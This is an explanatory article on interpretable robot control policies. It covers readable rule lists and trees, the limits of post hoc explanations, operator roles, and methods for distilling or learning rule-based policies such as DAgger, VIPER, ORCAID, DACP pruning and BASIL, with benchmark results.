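# Interpretable policies for robots under human supervision: readable rules, explanations to operators and auditing

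## Robot policies, readable rules and the people who supervise robots

A robot's policy is the part of its software that turns what it senses into what it does next. An interpretable policy is one whose decision logic a person can read, usually because an engineer or a learning algorithm has written it as if-then rules, a small tree of tests or a short program. Many newer robots run neural networks instead. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) write in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that such policies have thousands to millions of parameters, which interact in ways that make direct inspection difficult. Readability matters most where people work alongside robots, as in a warehouse or a hospital, because somebody has to predict what the robot will do, stop it, repair it, or find out why it hit a shelf.

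### The control loop

A robot runs a loop. Its sensors produce readings, software combines the readings into an estimate of the situation, the policy picks an action, and the motors carry it out. Then the loop starts again, often many times a second. The estimate is the robot's state: a set of quantities such as position, speed, battery charge and distance to the nearest person. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes a policy as

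π(s) = a

where s is the state, a is the action and π is the policy that connects them. Some policies are stochastic. They assign a probability to each possible action, written π(a|s), so the same state can lead to different actions on different occasions. Readable rules are usually deterministic, which helps anyone who has to predict the robot, since identical states always produce identical actions.

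Take an invented example, a warehouse cart with four rules in a fixed order:

1. If a person is nearer than 1 m, stop.
2. If a person is nearer than 3 m, drive at 0.3 m/s.
3. If the battery is below 15%, go to the charger.
4. Otherwise, follow the route at 1.5 m/s.

Suppose the nearest person is 2.4 m away and the battery is at 12%. The software checks the rules from the top and stops at the first one that holds. Rule 1 fails because 2.4 is not less than 1. Rule 2 holds, so the cart drives at 0.3 m/s. The software never reaches rule 3, although its condition is also true. If nobody had been within 3 m, rule 3 would have applied and the cart would have gone to the charger.

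By reading the four-line policy, an engineer can predict what the cart will do and also find and fix faults before it has moved. In a busy aisle where somebody is always within 3 m, rule 3 never fires and the battery eventually runs flat. Swapping rules 2 and 3 fixes this but creates a worse problem. Rule 3 sets no speed, so a cart with a low battery might drive fast towards a person until rule 1 stopped it at 1 m. A better repair is an extra rule between rules 1 and 2 that sends a cart with a low battery to the charger at 0.3 m/s when someone is near.

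The cart's policy is a rule list, a form that Nilsson defined precisely for robots in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*. The first true condition determines the action, and the software evaluates every condition continuously, so an action lasts exactly as long as its condition remains the first true one. Nilsson calls a list complete if at least one condition holds in every possible state. The word "otherwise" makes the cart's list complete. Nilsson also assumes some hysteresis in the conditions, meaning a gap between the value that switches an action on and the value that switches it off. Without this gap, slight sensor noise would make the cart lurch between 0.3 and 1.5 m/s when a person stands almost exactly 3 m away.

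The cart's rules only set priorities, so unlike Nilsson's scheme, they don't guarantee that the cart will reach a goal. In Nilsson's scheme, the programmer works backward from a goal, and each action is supposed to bring about a condition higher up the list. A robot following a complete list with that property always reaches the goal if its sensing and execution are free of errors.

### Other readable forms

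The same policy can be written as a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. The first test is whether anyone is closer than 3 m. If someone is, the second test is whether they are closer than 1 m, which determines whether the robot stops or drives slowly. If no one is, the robot checks its battery to decide whether to go to the charger or follow its route. Every state takes exactly two tests, whereas the rule list takes between one and three.

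Fuzzy rules replace sharp thresholds with conditions that can be partly true. Topin and colleagues describe a fuzzy controller as a set of if-then rules, written in words, whose outputs the controller combines. With the two rules "if the person is near, drive at 0.3 m/s" and "if the person is far, drive at 1.5 m/s", a distance of 2.4 m might count as near to degree 0.7 and far to degree 0.3. Weighting each rule's speed by its degree gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.66 m/s. The cart's speed now changes gradually, but a person has to do arithmetic to predict it.

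A behavior tree is a tree of conditions and actions that the software re-evaluates many times a second to choose which skill the robot runs, such as docking or route following. A short program can do anything the other forms can, and can also calculate, loop and call itself. Nilsson's three-line program for getting around obstacles does nothing if the robot is at the goal, takes the straight path if it is clear, and otherwise calls itself with a point beside the obstacle as the new goal.

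Research is spread unevenly across these forms. In a literature search that ended with 2024, Saulières counts 54 works in which the learning method produces a readable policy directly. Twenty use hierarchies of smaller policies (though only twelve of those aim at interpretability), twelve use rules, ten use decision trees and three use programs. Where researchers instead train a simple model to imitate an opaque policy, decision trees are the most common form, with seventeen works. The counts cover reinforcement learning in general, not just robotics, and show how often researchers have studied each form rather than how well it works.

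### From written rules to learned networks

Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the mid-1980s most researchers divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. The sensing system turned sensor data into a model of the world, the planner used the model to make a plan, and the execution system carried it out. Brooks (1985) objected in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* that such a robot can't run until every part has been built, and that changing one part can require changes to the parts it connects to.

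Brooks divided the problem by behavior instead. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects. The second makes the robot wander, the third makes it head for distant places that look reachable, and higher ones build maps and make plans. Each layer connects sensors to motors and works without the layers above it. A higher layer can suppress a lower layer's signals and substitute its own while the lower layer keeps running. Brooks named this design the subsumption architecture. The 1985 memo demonstrates it in a detailed simulation of a robot. The journal version, *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), reports a physical robot wandering around a laboratory under the architecture's control.

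Subsumption let robots react quickly, but its control programs were hard to read. Although each module is a simple machine, the modules run at their own pace and interfere with one another's signals, so the program doesn't show in any one place which behavior will prevail. Nilsson's ordered lists kept the continuous reaction to the world and set out the priorities in a single list.

Reinforcement learning removed the programmer from the choice of rules. In this kind of machine learning, a robot or a simulated copy of it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy to raise the total reward. One classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

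Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q value in the current state.

Q fits in a table when there are few states, but not when the states include camera images or many continuous quantities. Deep reinforcement learning then uses a neural network to approximate Q. A cart trained this way, with a reward for each delivery and a large penalty for each collision, might well learn to slow down near people. But nobody would have written down the distance at which it slows, such as "3 m", and nobody could find it by reading the network.

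### Reading the policy or explaining it afterward

With an interpretable policy, the explanation of an action is the part of the policy that produced it. If a cart slowed down because of rule 2, then rule 2 is the explanation. For a neural policy, researchers often build a separate tool to explain the action afterward. This post hoc explanation can be useful, but it isn't guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that it may not identify the actual cause of the action.

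Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, discusses a system close to robotics, proposed by Samantha Krening and colleagues, in which one model learns to act through reinforcement learning and another puts its strategy into words. The second model's training favors sentences that resemble explanations human players have given. Lipton points out that such sentences may sound plausible without describing the agent's decisions.

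Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the general case against relying on a separate model to explain a black box. If the explanation model matched the original everywhere, it could replace the original, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and its user cannot tell which cases those are.

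Rudin adds that two models can agree on nearly every output for different reasons. Suppose people walk the cart's aisles mainly during the day shift. A simple model could then predict "drive slowly" from the time of day. It would almost always be right, but it would badly mislead a supervisor about what happens when someone walks in at night.

Rudin's examples come from criminal justice and medicine, but the argument about fidelity rests on logic and so applies to robots too. How much it should worry a robot's owner depends on how the explanation is used. An engineer looking for faults can use an explanation that is right nine times in ten, because the engineer will test the suspected fault anyway, but that is not reliable enough for a supervisor deciding whether to step in front of the robot. An engineer can also replace the network with the simple model. The model's rules are then the real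 reasons for the robot's actions, though how well the model controls the robot remains an open question.

Lipton warns about post hoc methods but acknowledges that they can interpret an opaque model without reducing its performance. Lipton also cautions against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institutional bias against new methods. There may be no short list of rules that lets a robot grasp objects from camera images.

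### How readable is readable?

The word "interpretable" covers more than one property. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. The cart's policy easily meets this definition. Lipton also distinguishes the total size of a model from the work needed for one decision, since a large model can need little work per decision. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no tests can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings, but each decision takes only ten tests. After an incident, a person could trace a single action through the tree in a minute or two but could not hold the whole policy in mind.

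Whether a policy is readable depends on its size as well as its form. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Topin and colleagues claim simulatability only for sufficiently small trees, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's categories, achieves it by limiting tree depth. Rudin bases the size limit on an old estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. That estimate describes people in general and was not derived from operators watching a moving machine.

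Simulatability also concerns one action at a time. Brooks started from the principle that complex behavior may reflect a complex environment, and the cart is an example. A person can work out its next action exactly from its rules, but not where it will be in ten minutes, because that depends on who walks past.

Lipton's other useful notion is decomposability, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. The cart's rule list is decomposable because its inputs are distances and a battery charge. If the list used "feature 17 below 0.42" instead of "person nearer than 3 m", it would still be simulatable, since anyone can compare two numbers, but the reader would learn nothing about the warehouse.

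Intuitive parts of a model can mislead too. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative, depending on which other variables the model includes. Rules in a list can be misread in a similar way. Rule 3 applies only when nobody is within 3 m and the battery is below 15%, because a rule in the list applies only if none of the rules above it does. Someone who read rule 3 alone would think it sends every cart with a low battery to the charger. The further down a long list a rule is, the more conditions a reader must remember to understand it.

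### The people around the robot

"Operator" covers several jobs, and one person may do more than one in a shift. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Role | What the person needs to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation: the person steers the robot | Where the robot is, what surrounds it, how it responds to commands | Fractions of a second to seconds |
| Approval: the robot proposes, the person accepts or refuses | The proposed action, its likely result, the reason for it | As long as the robot can safely wait |
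| Supervision with the power to stop | Whether the present action is normal, and what comes next | Seconds |
| Maintenance | The whole policy, its thresholds, the condition of the sensors | Minutes to days |
| Investigation | The recorded states and actions, and the version of the rules then in force | Days to months |

The information has to suit the person as well as the moment. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, complained that robotics experts had built most interfaces for each other, and called for systems that people could use if they knew the work but not robotics.

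People who work with robots can have too much information. In *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked in such teams. Situational awareness here means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. From the interviews, they distinguish the awareness a person has from the awareness the situation requires, which rises when the environment gets harder or the robot becomes less capable. Too little awareness leads to missed or late actions, but they also list excess awareness as a fault because it overloads people. Interviews can reveal such patterns but don't measure how often they occur.

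Senaratne and colleagues also describe a measure of lateness, the delay between the moment a robot needs help and the moment a person notices. If a supervisor takes two seconds to notice a fault and press the stop button, the invented cart travels 3 m at 1.5 m/s, which is the distance from a person at which it is supposed to slow down. At 0.3 m/s it travels 0.6 m. Two seconds is too short to read rules, so a readable policy can help this supervisor only through what they learned beforehand, for instance that a cart doing 1.5 m/s two meters from a colleague is breaking rule 2. The person who approves actions can look at the rule while the cart waits.

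Standards bodies have begun to write such differences down. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, which has since ratified it (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023). The draft sets separate levels of transparency for five groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the levels start with a manual, followed by an interactive simulation, then a robot that can answer "why did you just do that?" and then "what would you do if…?". For investigators, they start with a recording of the robot's surroundings and progress to logs of sensor inputs, commands and motor outputs, then of high-level decisions, and then of the reasons for those decisions.

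Winfield and colleagues examine a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner and conclude that it need not log its reasons, since it has few behaviors and does not learn. The cart supports that conclusion, because an investigator with the logged state and the rule list can rerun the rules and recover the reason for every action. Rerunning a deterministic neural policy on the same log would reproduce the action but would not give a readable reason for it. In either case, the log has to contain both the raw sensor data and the software's estimate of the state. If a person stood 0.9 m away and the software estimated the distance as 2.4 m, rule 2 fired as written, and the fault lies in the estimate.

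## Extracting rules from a trained neural network

When a neural policy already works, engineers can try to copy its behavior into rules. They do this by distillation, which means training a simple model (the surrogate) to imitate a complex one (the teacher). They only need to feed the teacher states of their choosing and record the actions it returns, without looking inside the network.

### Why plain copying drifts

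The simplest way to extract rules is to run the neural policy, record each state with the network's action, and fit a decision tree to the records. The fitting algorithm tries many tests, such as "person nearer than 2.9 m", splits the records using the test that best separates the actions, and repeats the search within each group.

A tree fitted this way can match nearly all the records and still drive badly. Suppose a network has steered the warehouse cart down the middle of its aisles for a week. The records contain many thousands of states near the middle and almost none with the cart 40 cm to one side. When the tree takes over, a small steering error moves the cart 10 cm to the left. The records contain few examples there, so the tree's next action is more likely to be wrong. Another error takes the cart further left, where there are almost no examples.

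Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run and ε the probability that the copy's action differs from the teacher's, measured in the states the teacher visits. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost J satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. A cart that picks an action ten times a second for 100 seconds takes 1,000 steps. With ε = 0.001, the copy would make one mistake on average if it visited only states the teacher visits, but the bound allows 1,000, which means an error at every step. The bound is a worst case, but some problems reach it.

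More records of the same kind don't help. Ross and colleagues tested this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A human expert steered, and a linear formula learned to turn a shrunken image of the game into a steering value five times a second. When the formula was trained only to copy the expert, the kart kept falling off however many laps the expert drove, because the laps were much alike and included few recoveries from mistakes.

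### Letting the copy drive

Ross and colleagues repaired the drift with a loop they named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. With a neural teacher and a tree as the learner, it runs as follows:

1. The network drives. Record the states and its actions, and fit a first tree.
2. The tree drives, makes its own mistakes, and reaches states the network never visited.
3. Feed each of those states to the network and record the action it would have taken.
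4. Add the new records to all the old ones and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best in validation.

When the tree lets the cart drift 40 cm to the left, the network presumably labels that state "steer right", and the next tree has an example of how to recover.

The guarantee improves to roughly J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is measured on the states the copies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterward. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If a mistake can't be undone, as when a cart knocks over a shelf, u may be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again.

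On the racing track, each round of the loop added one lap of data, or about 1,000 records. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. With an earlier method that mixed several policies at random, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Ross and colleagues saw a similar effect in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. Plain copies got stuck against obstacles because the records had no examples of getting away from one. DAgger's early copies got stuck too, but the planner then labeled those states, and later copies escaped by jumping.

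Neural networks suit this loop as teachers because they can label thousands of states in seconds, whereas a human expert has to label each one by hand. However, the loop relies on the teacher's labels being right. The tree's mistakes may lead to states that were absent from the network's training, and the network's action in those states could be as poor as the tree's.

### Weighting the costly mistakes

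DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. In most states of most tasks, though, it hardly matters what the robot does for a tenth of a second, and in a few it matters enormously. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built this difference into a method called VIPER, which became the standard starting point for distilling policies into trees. It runs the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it resamples the records, drawing each state with a probability proportional to

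w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the teacher acts from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the total if the robot first takes action a and the teacher acts after that. The minimum is over all available actions, so the weight is the reward lost by taking the worst action in s instead of following the teacher.

Two of the cart's states, with invented values, show how the weighting works. With a person 0.9 m ahead, stopping has a value of 40, driving slowly 10 and driving at full speed −960, so the weight is 40 − (−960) = 1,000. In an empty aisle, full speed has a value of 60, driving slowly 57 and stopping 55, so the weight is 5. A record of the first state is therefore 200 times as likely to enter the training set as a record of the second, and the fitting algorithm will use more of its splits on states like the first.

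Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which choosing the copy that disagrees least with the teacher picks the wrong one. In a corridor, the teacher moves a robot left and turns off at one junction, where it collects the largest reward. A copy that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the junction, so it misses the turn and earns nothing. Another copy, which always goes right, disagrees with the teacher in almost every state but collects a reward nearly as large at the other end.

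Weighting also makes trees smaller. On the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of the screen image, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger, which doesn't use the weights, needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. A tree with 769 nodes is too large for a person to follow as a whole, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove properties of them.

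The weights are reliable only if the Q values are accurate. If the network's training included few collisions, it may misjudge how bad a collision is, and the states that most need a high weight may not get one. Taking the minimum over actions also works better for a short list of actions, such as up, down and stay, than for a motor torque that can take any value in a range.

### ORCAID: tests on weighted sums, formulas in the leaves

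Continuous actions are awkward for ordinary decision trees because each leaf holds one fixed action, so a smooth movement needs a great many leaves. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to imitate a network that controlled a simulated two-legged "half cheetah", although the tree scored 4,014 points to the network's 4,189. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) consider decision trees too simple for continuous control. In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, they distill networks into fuzzy rules, each with its own linear formula for the action.

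Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, keep the tree but change its tests and its leaves. An ordinary tree tests one quantity at a time, while ORCAID's tests compare a weighted sum of several quantities with a threshold, w·x ≤ b. Trees with such tests are called oblique. Suppose the cart should brake when it would reach a person within two seconds. With distance d and speed v, that is the single test d − 2v ≤ 0. An ordinary tree has to approximate this slanted boundary with a staircase, which needs more tests for every step. Oblique distillation existed before ORCAID. Saulières describes a method by Dai and colleagues whose tree had 1.1% as many parameters as the network it copied. ORCAID extends the idea to continuous actions, with states that may mix continuous and yes-or-no quantities.

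**Collecting states.** ORCAID runs the network and scales every quantity to between 0 and 1. A robot spends much of its time in a few kinds of state, which would dominate the fit, so ORCAID groups the visited states into clusters and keeps only the center of each. It then draws centers uniformly at random, adds a little noise to the continuous quantities, and records the network's action in each new state. The noise supplies some of the near-miss states that plain copying lacks.

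**Growing the tree.** In each leaf, ORCAID fits a linear formula for every action dimension. It judges a split by how well the formulas on the two sides fit:

loss = (n₁/n) · MSE₁ + (n₂/n) · MSE₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of states on each side, n is their total, and each MSE is the mean squared difference between a side's formulas and the network's actions. There are infinitely many slanted boundaries to choose from. ORCAID first compresses the states to fewer dimensions, tries many random boundaries that pass through recorded states, and keeps the best. If the loss is still too high, an evolutionary search adjusts the weights. ORCAID then drops from each leaf formula any quantity whose removal barely raises the error.

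For each pair of neighboring regions, ORCAID fits one formula to both and merges them if the error stays below a limit or rises by no more than 5% in either region. It then simplifies the logic of the merged conditions to produce a set of if-then rules.

These steps run inside a DAgger loop that keeps only the states where the rules and the network disagree strongly. The loop stops when no such states remain or when another round lowers the reward.

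### Mountain Car in two rules

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which a car at the bottom of a valley has too little power to drive straight out and must rock back and forth to build up energy. For one network, ORCAID merged a tree of depth three into two rules:

1. If c₀, c₂ or c₃ holds, accelerate by 0.8x + 0.4.
2. Otherwise, accelerate by 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

Here x is position, v is velocity, and c₀, c₂ and c₃ are tests of the kind just described. Negative acceleration is to the left. With x and v between 0 and 1, the first formula gives values between 0.4 and 1.2 and the second between −1.4 and −0.3, so rule 1 always pushes right and rule 2 always pushes left. The three tests therefore determine when the push changes direction, and the formulas determine only its strength. This would be difficult to learn from the network's weights.

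Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure a model's size by adding three counts. In this model, the tests contain five coefficients, the two rules refer to the tests six times, and the formulas contain 2 + 3 = 5 coefficients, for a size of 16. The model earned the same reward as the network. It was smaller than average and earned more reward, since over nine runs ORCAID's Mountain Car models had an average size of 24 and earned 98% of the network's reward.

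### Nine tasks

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary decision trees and two established rule learners, Cubist and RuleFit. Cubist produces rules with single-quantity tests and linear formulas, while RuleFit builds one linear model out of many rules. All the methods used the DAgger loop. Each result is an average over nine runs, three surrogates for each of three trained networks, with 1,000 test episodes per model. The table gives each model's reward as a percentage of the network's, followed by the model's size.

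| Simulated task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98%, 24 | 99%, 185 | 97%, 49 | 82%, 61 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 59 | 93%, 1,625 | 95%, 250 | 60%, 43 |
| Lunar Lander | 90%, 316 | 39%, 4,099 | 88%, 1,161 | 79%, 137 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84%, 19 | 85%, 848 | 82%, 27 | 78%, 61 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103%, 146 | 5%, 4,147 | 69%, 1,595 | 7%, 94 |
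| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 80%, 457 | 56%, 3,328 | 81%, 4,820 | 42%, 212 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 62 | 95%, 2,384 | 101%, 2,761 | 87%, 109 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 89%, 720 | 17%, 4,238 | 86%, 850 | 85%, 287 |
| Half Cheetah | 78%, 3,215 | 47%, 6,032 | 85%, 7,500 | 46%, 721 |

(For Half Cheetah, the detailed results in the same paper give ORCAID 84%.)

ORCAID's clearest advantage is the small size of its policies. Cubist gets about as much reward on most tasks but needs more numbers, 45 times as many on Swimmer. The comparison with ordinary trees is less clear because the size measure exaggerates how large they are. For every leaf, it adds the number of state variables to the leaf's depth. A Mountain Car tree with seven tests and eight leaves therefore has a size of 40, although its thresholds and actions are only 15 numbers. With a simpler count, ORCAID's advantage over trees would shrink, but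 its policies would still be smaller on most tasks.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's actions match the network's. On test states, Cubist had lower error than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks, the same error on Inverted Double Pendulum and higher error on Mountain Car.

Training is quick for small tasks. For Mountain Car, ORCAID took about 20 seconds, an ordinary tree 5, RuleFit 10 and Cubist 40. For Half Cheetah, ORCAID took about 30 minutes, an ordinary tree 15 seconds, RuleFit 2 minutes and Cubist 22 minutes.

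Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the DAgger loop, a Swimmer model of depth two earned 72% of the network's reward instead of 90%, but the Pendulum models lost no reward. With fixed actions in place of formulas, a Pendulum model of depth three earned 78% instead of 92%. Cutting the number of clusters on Swimmer from 100 to 5 reduced the depth-two model's share to 70%.

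There is little evidence that people could read these rules. Six language models scored pairs of surrogates on 15 questions without seeing how well either performed. They scored ORCAID higher than ordinary trees on most tasks (4.3 to 2.1 out of 5 on Mountain Car, for example), but lower on Hopper and Half Cheetah. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a study with people to future work. A condition from one of their Pendulum models shows why such a study would be useful. It amounts to 0.24y + 0.97ω ≥ 0.60, where y is a coordinate of the pendulum's tip and ω is its angular velocity. In Lipton's terms, the condition is simulatable but hardly decomposable, because the sum has no everyday name.

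The largest task had 17 state variables and six action dimensions, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues expect that larger tasks may require reducing the state first. They model only deterministic policies. All nine tasks are simulations that give the policy exact positions and speeds, so the results provide little evidence about robots that work from camera images.

### Pruning a tree that is too large

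Another approach is to distill the network into a large decision tree and then prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten pretrained networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compared three pruning methods.

Depth pruning cuts every branch at a chosen depth and puts the most common action there. Impurity pruning computes 1 − Σpₖ² for each node, where pₖ is the share of action k among the recorded states that reach it. If the action is "drive slowly" in 90% of those states and "stop" in 10%, the impurity is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. When the impurity is below a chosen limit, the whole branch becomes one leaf, "drive slowly". Usage-based pruning, which Ringer and Tokic call DACP, runs the policy, counts how often each node is used, and removes the least-used nodes in batches. After each cut by any of these methods,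 a cleaning step merges neighboring leaves that hold the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing what it does.

DACP accepts a cut only if the pruned tree, run again in the task, still earns enough. The required reward is

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

R_prev is the reward after the last accepted cut, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200, one step may lower the reward by 5% of that, and the floor is 80% of it. Then Δ = 10, Φ = 160 and Γ = 190. After a cut that leaves the tree at 185, the next version must earn at least 175. After a lucky test of 215, it must earn at least 190 rather than 205, because Γ keeps one good score from blocking all later cuts. If a batch of cuts fails, DACP halves it and tries each half, repeating until it has isolated the nodes that matter.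 The log of accepted cuts and measured rewards shows an auditor how the tree reached its current form.

DACP did best on most tasks. It reduced the tree for CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, to six leaves with no loss of performance. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the tree with 1,024 leaves earned 236.5 points, about 90% of the network's score. The tree's score dropped to 137.9 with 116 leaves, rose to 206.4 (78% of the network's) with 32, and fell to 185.3 with 29.

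The score falls by a hundred points and then recovers most of them as the tree keeps shrinking, which suggests that the tests are noisy. The spread around these averages runs from 91 to 164 points. If the standard deviation is 130, even an average over 100 landings has a standard error of 13, which is more than 5% of the starting score. A re-execution test with a 5% tolerance would therefore accept some harmful cuts and reject some harmless ones.

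On the hardest bodies, the tree scored well below the network even before pruning. It earned 5,023 points on Half Cheetah, compared with the network's 8,898, and 1,815 on Walker2d, a simulated pair of legs, compared with 3,917. Ringer and Tokic attribute the gap to the cap on leaves. They also doubt that the number of leaves is a good measure of readability, since a larger tree with meaningful tests may be easier to follow than a smaller one without them.

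### High average agreement and rare dangerous states

Fidelity is normally averaged over the states a robot visits, so each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose somebody is within 1 m of the cart in one of every 10,000 states, and the surrogate drives on in all of those but matches the network in the rest. Its fidelity is 99.99%, although at ten actions a second the cart meets such a state about every 17 minutes on average.

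Without safeguards, usage-based pruning makes this worse. The branch that stops the cart for a person at 1 m is among the least used in the tree, so it is among the first candidates for removal. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, and the reward check is meant to keep them from being pruned. But the check only works for branches that are used during the test runs. If nobody steps in front of the cart in those runs, removing the branch doesn't lower the reward, so the check won't prevent it.

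Good test scores don't rule out such gaps either. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a simplified Pong perfectly into a tree with 31 nodes, and the tree played perfectly too. A solver then searched all the permitted starting positions, instead of a sample, and found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, but they had no way to search it as thoroughly and note that it might fail from others. A player that loses about one game in 17 could still play 50 games without a loss.

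VIPER's weights and ORCAID's clustering both help with rare dangerous states. With clustering, a cluster of rare states supplies as many training examples as a cluster of common ones. Both methods help only if the dangerous states turn up. Engineers who know the dangers can create those states on purpose, for instance by placing a simulated person at every angle and every distance up to 3 m, and report fidelity on them separately from the overall average.

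Average error is also a poor guide to performance. On Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error, but ORCAID's rules achieved 103% of the network's reward and Cubist's 69%. On Inverted Pendulum, a single Cubist rule, a weighted sum of the state, achieved 101%. Allowing a second rule cut the error by about 30%, but the reward fell to 63%. Mean squared error doesn't reflect the direction of errors, yet small errors that all push a pole the same way will topple it, while larger ones that alternate may do no harm.

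### Describing the network or replacing it

A warehouse could keep using the network to control the cart and give supervisors the distilled tree as a description of the network, or it could replace the network with the tree.

A tree meant to describe the network should be judged by its fidelity to the network in the states the network visits. If the tree replaces the network, disagreement between them no longer matters in itself, and the tree should be judged by how well it performs in the states it reaches on its own.

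Some of these methods therefore suit one use better than the other. DAgger collects states that the tree reaches by mistake, and a replacement needs training on those states. A tree meant to describe the network may waste splits on them, because the network might never reach them. Pruning by reward can be justified only for a replacement. The acceptance test doesn't check whether the smaller tree still does what the network does, so a 32-leaf tree that lands well may explain the network badly.

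Ringer and Tokic report a case in which a tree outperformed the network it was distilled from. On the version of Lunar Lander with discrete actions, the network averaged 149 points and the unpruned tree averaged 233. They suspect that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalized better. The higher score is a reason to use the tree to fly the lander. But a perfect copy of the network would have scored about 149, so the tree probably acts differently in states that matter, and an engineer who studied it to find out why the network lands badly could be misled.

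An owner who replaces the network with a tree also has to test the tree as a new policy, because the network's test results don't carry over. The tree can fail where the network succeeded, as the Pong tree did. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest that rules like ORCAID's could replace the network, and that further training in the task might improve them. Rules trained further would no longer be a copy of the network, which would serve only as their starting point.

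## Learning rules directly, and what readability costs in performance

A robot can also learn rules from its own trial and error, without copying a network. But rules are hard to train with gradient descent, the method used for neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts every number in the network slightly in whichever direction improves the result. Changing one of the cart's thresholds from 3 m to 3.01 m leaves its behavior the same in nearly every state, so there is usually no slight improvement to follow. Some methods therefore search without gradients, and others make the switch between rules gradual during training.

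### Evolving a rule list

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate policies, tests each one in the task, and makes new candidates by combining and altering the best. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) applies this search to rule lists. Each rule has one or more conditions, joined by "and", followed by an action. A condition requires one state quantity to be less than or greater than a threshold from a preset list. Rule order works as it does in the cart's list, and a fallback action covers states that no rule matches. The user can fix the number of rules in advance.

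BASIL scores each list by

fitness = average reward − λ × number of comparisons

where λ sets the price of complexity. With λ = 0.5, a list that earns 480 with 7 comparisons has a fitness of 476.5 and beats one that earns 485 with 20 comparisons, whose fitness is 475.

BASIL also keeps an archive of diverse rule lists, arranged in a grid by number of rules and average threshold size. Each cell holds the fittest list found so far with those characteristics. A good three-rule list therefore never competes with a slightly better eight-rule list, and the user can choose among lists of different lengths. Average threshold size is a crude measure of behavior, since two lists that act identically can have different thresholds and land in different cells.

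In the experiments, the search started from 200 random lists, tested each over five episodes, and bred from the best quarter for up to 500 generations. Shahnazari and colleagues compared the resulting lists with a deep Q-network on three standard simulated tasks. CartPole gives a point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. Acrobot, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip up to a target height, and Mountain Car both deduct a point for every step.

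| Task | BASIL: reward, training time | Network: reward, training time | Size of BASIL's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500, under 4 s | 500, 63 s | 1 rule, 2 comparisons |
| Mountain Car | −88.7, under 40 s | −108.2, 184 s | 5 rules, 7 comparisons |
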